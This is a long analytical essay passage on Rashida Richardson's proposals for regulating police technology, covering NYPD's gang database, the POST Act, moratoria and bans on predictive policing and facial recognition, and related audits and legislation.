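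Punitive outcomes are a reasonable basis for defining suspect development systems, and the definition leaves more questions open than the objection suggests. Researchers can still check whether people on a list face more stops or heavier charges. A punitive system may also be justified. Richardson and Kak count sex offender registries as criminal intelligence databases, and many people would call those registries punitive and still keep them. But nobody can present punitive outcomes as a discovery about suspect development systems, because the definition excludes any system without them.

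The definition would also be awkward to use in a law. Richardson and Kak want governments to use the framework when deciding whether to build a system, but the system's outcomes may not be known until people have used it for years. A law could instead define these systems by their purpose, and cover any list of people whom police intend to watch but have not charged with a crime.

### The audit in New York

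The coalition sent its letter to the inspector general for New York's police on September 22, 2020, eleven days after the Slate article. Richardson signed it as a visiting scholar at Rutgers Law School, and AI Now signed separately. The coalition asked for an independent audit to help the public and lawmakers decide "whether this NYPD program should be continued at all". Richardson's signature is good evidence that she supported an audit, but not that she wrote the letter or wanted the database abolished. In the 2022 article, she and Kak allow for both reform and abolition, and suggest abolishing systems whose harms cannot be remedied.

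The inspector general's office, part of the city's Department of Investigation, published its findings in April 2023. It had been investigating for five years, so the letter did not prompt the inquiry. According to *Probe of NYPD gang database finds no evidence of harm*, a news report from that month, the office found no "evidence of harm" to the people listed. That finding is hard to interpret because people who don't know they are in a database can't easily report that they were denied bail or an apartment because of it.

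Hoodline (2026), a local news site, reports that the office also made 17 recommendations, including clearer entry criteria, several levels of review before police renew an entry, and notice to parents when police list a minor. The police accepted more than half, according to ArcaMax. Critics thought the report was too mild. The sociologist Alex Vitale said in *Activists renew calls to end NYPD gang database, criticize city's review* that the city should end the database even if it could fix the procedures.

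In October 2025 the New York City Department of Investigation reported that the police had fully carried out four of the eight recommendations it had re-examined and partly carried out the other four. It wanted timelier reviews of whether each person still belonged in the gang database. It also made 13 new recommendations. By then the database had shrunk from 16,141 people in December 2022 to 8,563.

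### The case for keeping it

Police Commissioner Jessica Tisch defends the database as a tool against gun violence. In April 2025, she said detectives had used it to investigate 16 alleged members of two gangs, and she called efforts to abolish it "dangerous" (City & State, 2025).

The Vital City essay makes the case in more detail, citing a study of more than 20 cities in which gangs and similar groups made up less than 1 percent of the population but were linked to more than half of shootings and homicides. The essay argues that after a gang shooting, officers need to know who is likely to retaliate and who is likely to be shot next. This supports Richardson and Kak's view that the database is a predictive tool, though the essay reaches the opposite conclusion about whether to keep it.

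Its best evidence is an evaluation of gang "takedowns", or mass arrests, in New York public housing between 2011 and 2019. Shootings in and around the housing fell by about a third in the first year, with no sign that they had moved elsewhere. But the evaluation measured the effect of the arrests rather than a gang database, and detectives might have built the cases without one. The arrests also caught many people whom prosecutors did not consider gang members. The coalition letter notes that this was true of half of the 120 defendants in a 2016 Bronx raid.

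The essay also warns that without the database, officers might stop more young Black and Latino men because they would not know whom to look for. It compares this to laws that bar employers from asking about criminal records. In one experiment, white applicants received 7 percent more callbacks than Black applicants before such a law and 43 percent more afterward. The essay acknowledges a lack of known research on whether ending a gang database has a similar effect. The comparison also assumes that the database gives police reliable information, which is disputed. The G.A.N.G.S. Coalition (2025), which campaigns against the database, says police have admitted that most people listed have no felony convictions and no involvement in gun violence.

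Police cut the number of names in the database by nearly half in less than three years, and in 2025 the city recorded 688 shootings, the fewest on record. That makes it hard to argue that the city needed all 16,000 names. The remaining entries may still be useful, since reviewers presumably removed the least active people first.

### What happened after two cities ended theirs

Portland, Oregon, announced in 2017 that it would delete its gang database. Activists in Chicago had campaigned against that city's database since 2017 and sued the city in 2018, so Richardson and Kak understate the opposition when they write that the police announced its replacement to "minimal outcry". A civilian oversight commission unanimously rejected the replacement on September 7, 2023. Chicago Contrarian's *Chicago Discards the Gang Database* (2023) predicted that gangs would "march across Chicago".

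Sandhya Kajeepeta of the Thurgood Marshall Institute found no meaningful change in crime rates in either city after its database ended. The institute has an interest in the result because it belongs to the Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organization that, with others, sued New York over its database in April 2025. Two cities are also a small sample, and many other things affect crime. A modest effect on gang shootings could easily go unnoticed in overall crime rates.

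Counting only gang crimes would not solve the problem. Chicago's recorded gang crime fell to its lowest level in two decades in 2023, but Illinois Policy's *4,098 Chicagoans killed in gang crime in 20 years* suggests that police may have become less able to identify gang crime without the database. Officers may also keep informal lists after an official one ends; some California departments kept them alongside CalGang. The comparison is decent evidence against predictions of a large crime wave, but it can't rule out a smaller increase.

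### The abolition bill

New York's abolition bill, Introduction 798, would have closed the database, barred any replacement, and let people who had been listed see their records. The police told a Council hearing in February 2025 that the bill made no exceptions, even for transnational criminal organizations, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Consequences of eliminating the gang database* (2025). The bill's sponsor, Althea Stevens, argued that other cities had ended their databases without an increase in crime.

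The bill did not pass before the Council's session ended. Stevens introduced a new one with the same aim, Introduction 460, on January 29, 2026. Intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 460* (2026) lists 26 of the Council's 51 members as sponsors, a bare majority, along with the city's public advocate. The new bill was still in committee in early December 2026.

As a candidate, Mayor Zohran Mamdani supported abolishing the gang database, but he kept Tisch, who opposes abolition, as police commissioner. In April 2026 the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (S.T.O.P., 2026), a privacy group, accused him of retreating from abolition to reform. Richardson had joined the Mayor's Office a month earlier, but that does not show that she influenced his position or shares it.

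## Disclosure, community control, moratorium or ban

Most of Richardson's proposals have been milder than abolishing a gang database, which is among the strongest remedies proposed for a police technology. They include laws that make police disclose the technology they use, rules on what a city may buy, and a temporary halt while experts study the effects.

### Disclosure and the POST Act

In March 2017, members of the New York City Council introduced the Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act, which the NYCLU had helped draft while Richardson was its legislative counsel. The bill required the police to publish a policy for each surveillance tool, covering its capabilities, the rules for using it, data security and the likely effects on privacy. It gave the public 45 days to comment on a draft, and the police commissioner had to consider the comments but didn't have to follow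 them. The department's inspector general was to check whether officers kept to the policies.

The NYCLU testified for the bill that June. According to the ACLU's *NYCLU Presses City Council for Public Oversight of NYPD Surveillance Tools* (2017), the police had used Stingrays, devices that spy on nearby cell phones, more than 1,000 times between 2008 and May 2015. They had no written policy for this and relied on lower-level court orders instead of warrants. They also refused to release records about the possible health risks of the X-ray vans they used to look inside cars and buildings. Richardson said that keeping such information secret "poses a threat to our democracy".

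DNAinfo (2017) reported that top police officials said at the same hearing that the bill was "insane" and would show criminals and terrorists how to avoid detection. Details of what a device can do might help someone evade it, but that risk doesn't explain why the police had no written policy on Stingrays.

The Council passed the Act in June 2020. While urging it to do so, the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, had pointed out that other cities had gone further. Some required police to get their city council's approval before acquiring a surveillance tool, a power that New York's law gave to nobody outside the police department.

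In Document Journal's *A closer look at New York City's landmark POST Act* (2020), Richardson said the Act "was never meant to be a solution". That November she seemed to put more faith in disclosure. In a New York Times story that the NZ Herald also carried, she said "the only thing that can improve this black box" of predictive policing was the spread of transparency laws. But the problem she was describing was that nobody knew how many departments used these tools, whether they worked, or whether most departments had policies to keep their use constitutional. She published a proposal for a moratorium the same month, so she can't have thought disclosure was enough.

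### The task force that couldn't get a list

In August 2017, New York City Council member James Vacca introduced a bill that would have made city agencies publish the source code of algorithms they used to target services, impose penalties or police the city. Richardson testified at the bill's hearing in October. In December, the Council dropped the source code requirement and instead created a task force to recommend rules.

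City agencies wouldn't give the task force even a basic list of the automated systems they used, according to Nextgov's *New York Just Set a ‘Dangerous Precedent’ on Algorithms, Experts Warn* (2019). After the task force's report came out in November 2019, the mayor created a post for an algorithms officer. Richardson dismissed the post as a way for the city to look as if it had acted, and in Politics NY's *“Shadow Report” Clashes With City Algorithms Report* (2019) she called the report "a disappointment". Human Rights Watch (2019) noted that the city's new oversight arrangements exempted the police's investigative tools. One was Patternizr, which the police had built to look for patterns of crime.

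Richardson edited a response, *Confronting Black Boxes* (2019), with more than twenty contributors from AI Now and other groups. They wanted the police to publish a list of every automated system in use, planned or in development, and to assess the racial effects of any new system, with public comment, before acquiring it. They also wanted the police to refuse any contract that restricted audits or kept defense lawyers from learning how a tool was used in a case. Lawyers in New Orleans had faced the latter problem with Palantir.

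The contributors, who did not object to prediction itself, asked the city to study whether software could identify police officers, prosecutors and jail staff at high risk of misconduct.

### What a city should ask before it buys

Richardson asks officials what problem they want to solve and whether the technology solves it. The shadow report turns these questions into a procedure. An agency would have to justify in writing its choice of an automated system over spending the money on services, and show which alternatives it had considered. Its contract would require a published study of the tool's accuracy, its effect on different groups and its value compared with existing practice. Vendors would waive trade secrecy, and the city would not cover their legal costs if the tool caused harm.

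Richardson told Nextgov that New York should use its purchasing power to deal only with companies willing to disclose how their technology works and whom it could harm. This is a good approach for a city with New York's budget, but it would work less well for a small town. Purchasing rules also don't cover technology a city gets for free, as New Orleans did from Palantir. The shadow report partly addresses this by recommending an impact assessment before an agency acquires or develops any system, whether or not it pays. Richardson returned to the subject in a May 2021 guide to government procurement.

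These rules give residents a chance to comment, but the agency still decides. The school district in Lockport, a small city in western New York, for example, bought a facial recognition system for its schools and switched it on in January 2020 over the objections of parents and the NYCLU. "Bottom-Up Biometric Regulation", a 2020 chapter by Richardson and Stefanie Coyle of the NYCLU, discusses the case. The opponents had more success with the state legislature, which passed a moratorium on biometric technology in schools until 2022 and ordered the state's Education Department to study the subject. In September 2023, after the study, the state's education commissioner banned facial recognition in schools.

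The moratorium worked as its supporters say a moratorium should, stopping the technology while officials gathered evidence for a lasting decision. But the community did not control the outcome locally, because it needed the state to overrule the district.

### Has Richardson called for a ban?

AI Now's annual reports took increasingly strong positions on facial recognition. The 2018 report called for "stringent regulation" and a right for communities to reject the technology, but not for a moratorium. The 2019 report asked governments and businesses to "halt all use of facial recognition in sensitive social and political contexts" until researchers had fully studied the risks and adequate regulations were in place. Both reports credit Richardson as one of many authors, and her 2023 CV lists only the 2018 report, so they are weaker evidence of her position than of AI Now's.

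Richardson's clearest statement under her own name is her November 2020 proposal for the German Marshall Fund, *Addressing the Harmful Effects of Predictive Analytics Technologies*. She calls for a moratorium on government use of predictive analytics, in housing and child welfare as well as policing. The Government Accountability Office and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would lead a study of the technology's benefits and risks and consult communities where agencies had used it. She also wants impact assessments, and annual disclosure of any such tools that agencies buy or use with federal money.

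The proposal has no end date, and Richardson puts the burden on the government to prove that its tools do not worsen inequality. Few agencies could prove that quickly, so the halt might last for years. Read literally, the proposal would also stop the software for spotting police misconduct that the shadow report had recommended that the city consider a year earlier.

Richardson doesn't appear to have called for an outright ban on predictive policing or facial recognition in her own name. The headline *Predictive policing algorithms are racist. They need to be dismantled* goes further than her remarks in the article, which describe the problem. She and Kak have suggested abolishing systems whose harms cannot be remedied, but that suggestion doesn't specify which systems qualify.

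As an example of how the police might reduce racial harm, contributors to the shadow report suggest banning the use of data from discriminatory enforcement. If Richardson and colleagues are right that no filter can separate tainted police records from sound ones, this would come close to a ban on the software for a department with a long record of misconduct. The department could keep the software but would have no data to run it on.

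Richardson doesn't seem to have said anything in public about police technology since joining the Mayor's Office in March 2026.

### Three kinds of prohibition

In *Facial Recognition in the Public Sector* (2021), a brief for the German Marshall Fund, Richardson surveys the legal options without choosing one. A ban prohibits use outright, while a moratorium ends on a set date or when certain conditions are met. Either can be unconditional and apply to every government use. A sectoral prohibition covers one field, such as policing, housing or schools. Other prohibitions cover a specific use. California, New Hampshire and Oregon, for example, had prohibited facial recognition on police body cameras.

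Richardson counts nine American jurisdictions with unconditional bans, but she warns that exemptions can undermine a law. San Francisco's 2019 law, as she describes it, doesn't stop the city's police from outsourcing a facial recognition search. A detective with a shop camera's picture of a robber could ask the police in a neighboring city to search their mugshots for the face, then follow up on any name they provide. Boston's law, from June 2020, also prohibits officials from obtaining facial recognition results through an agreement with a third party or a request to one, so the detective's request would be illegal there.

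If the neighboring police sent the name without being asked, San Francisco's exemption for information received inadvertently might apply. Boston's law, as Richardson describes it, doesn't clearly cover that case either.

San Francisco's law may be stricter than Richardson thought. The Washington Post reported in May 2024 that the city's police had asked outside agencies for at least five face searches since the ban, and a department spokesman said those requests had violated the ordinance. In that case the main weakness was enforcement. Most of the bans Richardson counts let people sue over violations, but people can't sue over a search they never learn about, so a ban also depends on disclosure.

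### Does disclosure make surveillance respectable?

Shakeer Rahman, a lawyer and organizer with the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, argues in *Police Technology and the Danger of Reform* (2022) that reform itself is the danger, because police have long used it to acquire new resources and political cover. His main example is Operation LASER, a Los Angeles program, built on Palantir's platform, that listed people and places for police to target. The police described everyone on the lists as a "chronic offender", but a fifth had no past arrests. The department ended the program in April 2019 and a year later announced a new framework for using data, which it promoted as improving accountability.

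Rahman also asks critics of data-driven policing what police should use instead. He writes that relying on officers' own judgment would leave the subjective racism that data was supposed to replace. He concludes that policing should be abolished.

Rahman doesn't mention Richardson or disclosure laws, but other critics have made a similar argument about the POST Act. MediaJustice, a campaign group, describes their concern that such laws legitimize surveillance without limiting police power. The Act does give the police a procedure to cite, and it can't stop them from using a tool.

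Still, the Los Angeles case only partly supports Rahman. The new framework fits his argument that police rebrand programs they have to give up. But the figure for people with no arrests comes from a review by the police commission's inspector general, published a month before LASER ended. The timing doesn't prove that the review ended the program, but the review gave opponents a fact the department could not easily dismiss. If nobody outside the police had seen the data, campaigners would have had a harder time showing that the "chronic offender" label was false.

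The POST Act has had mixed results. After it passed, the police published a list of their surveillance tools for the first time. But in 2022 the inspector general found that the department was not fully complying, according to News 12's *NYPD pushed to be more transparent on surveillance technology* (2023). The Brennan Center's *NYPD Continues to Dodge Surveillance Transparency Laws* (2024) reports that the second audit after that found police still withholding information. Brooklyn Defender Services, a public defender group, called the disclosures misleading or incomplete. According to the Brennan Center, the Council added reporting requirements in April 2025 and tightened the wording that had let the department avoid real transparency.

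In her 2021 brief, Richardson notes a view that transparency laws work only where oversight bodies cooperate and advocates keep up the pressure. New York had an inspector general who published critical audits, and it had several organizations that followed them closely, but closing the gaps in the law still took almost five years. Such laws will probably achieve less in cities that have neither.

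### Are the arguments for bans out of date?

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, makes the opposite criticism. Its *Facial Recognition Technology* argues that critics often confuse facial recognition, which estimates how likely two images are to show the same person, with facial characterization, which guesses a person's gender, age or race from one image. CSIS says that many claims of inaccuracy are about facial characterization or are out of date. It cites a 2021 NIST report that found large improvements in accuracy and fewer racial and gender differences among the more accurate systems. It argues that bans would give up benefits to public safety.

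The criticism about confusion applies to the shadow report. Its contributors say that facial recognition reinforces racial and gender bias, but they cite "Gender Shades", a study of software that classifies gender, and research on reading emotions from faces. Neither shows how often police software picks the wrong person.

More accurate facial recognition would address only part of the case for restrictions. In her brief, Richardson also objects to the photos that police search. Mugshot databases can include people whom prosecutors never charged, and Black and Latino people are overrepresented in them. Even an accurate program can suggest only people who are in the database.

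The number of false matches also depends on the size of the database. If police searched a million photos with software that wrongly flags one stranger in 100,000, they would get about ten false matches. Software ten times as accurate would still produce about one, and if the real offender isn't in the database, that innocent person may be the only lead.

How the police act on a match then matters more than the error rate. In January 2025 The Washington Post reported that at least eight Americans had been wrongly arrested after facial recognition matches, and that officers in 15 departments had arrested people without independent evidence linking them to the crime. In April 2025, New York police arrested Trevis Williams after a match and a photo lineup in which the victim picked him out, although he was about eight inches taller than the man the victim had described. Such a lineup is poor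 confirmation because the software selects a person who looks like the suspect, and the witness may well pick that person for the same reason.

The eight known cases can't be used to calculate an error rate because nobody knows how many searches police have run or how many mistakes remain hidden. The cases also don't show how many crimes the searches helped solve. CSIS says a ban would lose that benefit, but doesn't quantify it.

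CSIS and Richardson disagree less about the rest. CSIS wants impact assessments, audits, annual public reports and a rule that police investigate further before relying on a match. It says the law could require transparency for every domestic use. Its position is close to the disclosure rules Richardson has supported for years. The main difference is that she would also halt some tools until the government had shown they were safe.

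### Bans in practice

In June 2020, Santa Cruz became the first American city to ban predictive policing, and Oakland followed in January 2021, according to *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*. The effect of such a ban depends heavily on how the law defines prediction. At least one American ordinance exempts software that collects or displays past crime statistics. Under that exemption, police could look at a map of last month's burglaries and send patrols to the same streets a forecast would have flagged.

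A December 2020 ordinance in New Orleans banned facial recognition and predictive policing. It is unclear whether the ban on predictive policing would have covered Palantir's program, since the company denied using statistical models.

The first prohibition lasted about a year and a half, until July 2022, when the council let the police use facial recognition to investigate violent crimes. In May 2025 The Washington Post revealed that officers had been receiving live alerts since early 2023 from a private nonprofit's network of more than 200 facial recognition cameras, although the ordinance allowed searches only for particular suspects. The police superintendent had paused the alerts in April 2025. Richardson had identified this risk in San Francisco's law in 2021, when she wrote that private companies could run the analysis and pass the results to police.

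The European Union has a narrower ban. Since February 2025, its AI Act has prohibited systems that use only profiling or personality traits to assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime. The ban doesn't cover systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime when that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts.

Chicago's Strategic Subject List would be a hard case under this rule. It scored people automatically and without reference to any particular crime, which is what the ban is meant to prevent. But it used arrest records, and the police could argue that the score was never the sole basis for a visit because officers made the final decision. The score also counted likely victims, while the European ban covers only likely offenders. PredPol's maps generally fall outside the ban because they don't assess individuals.
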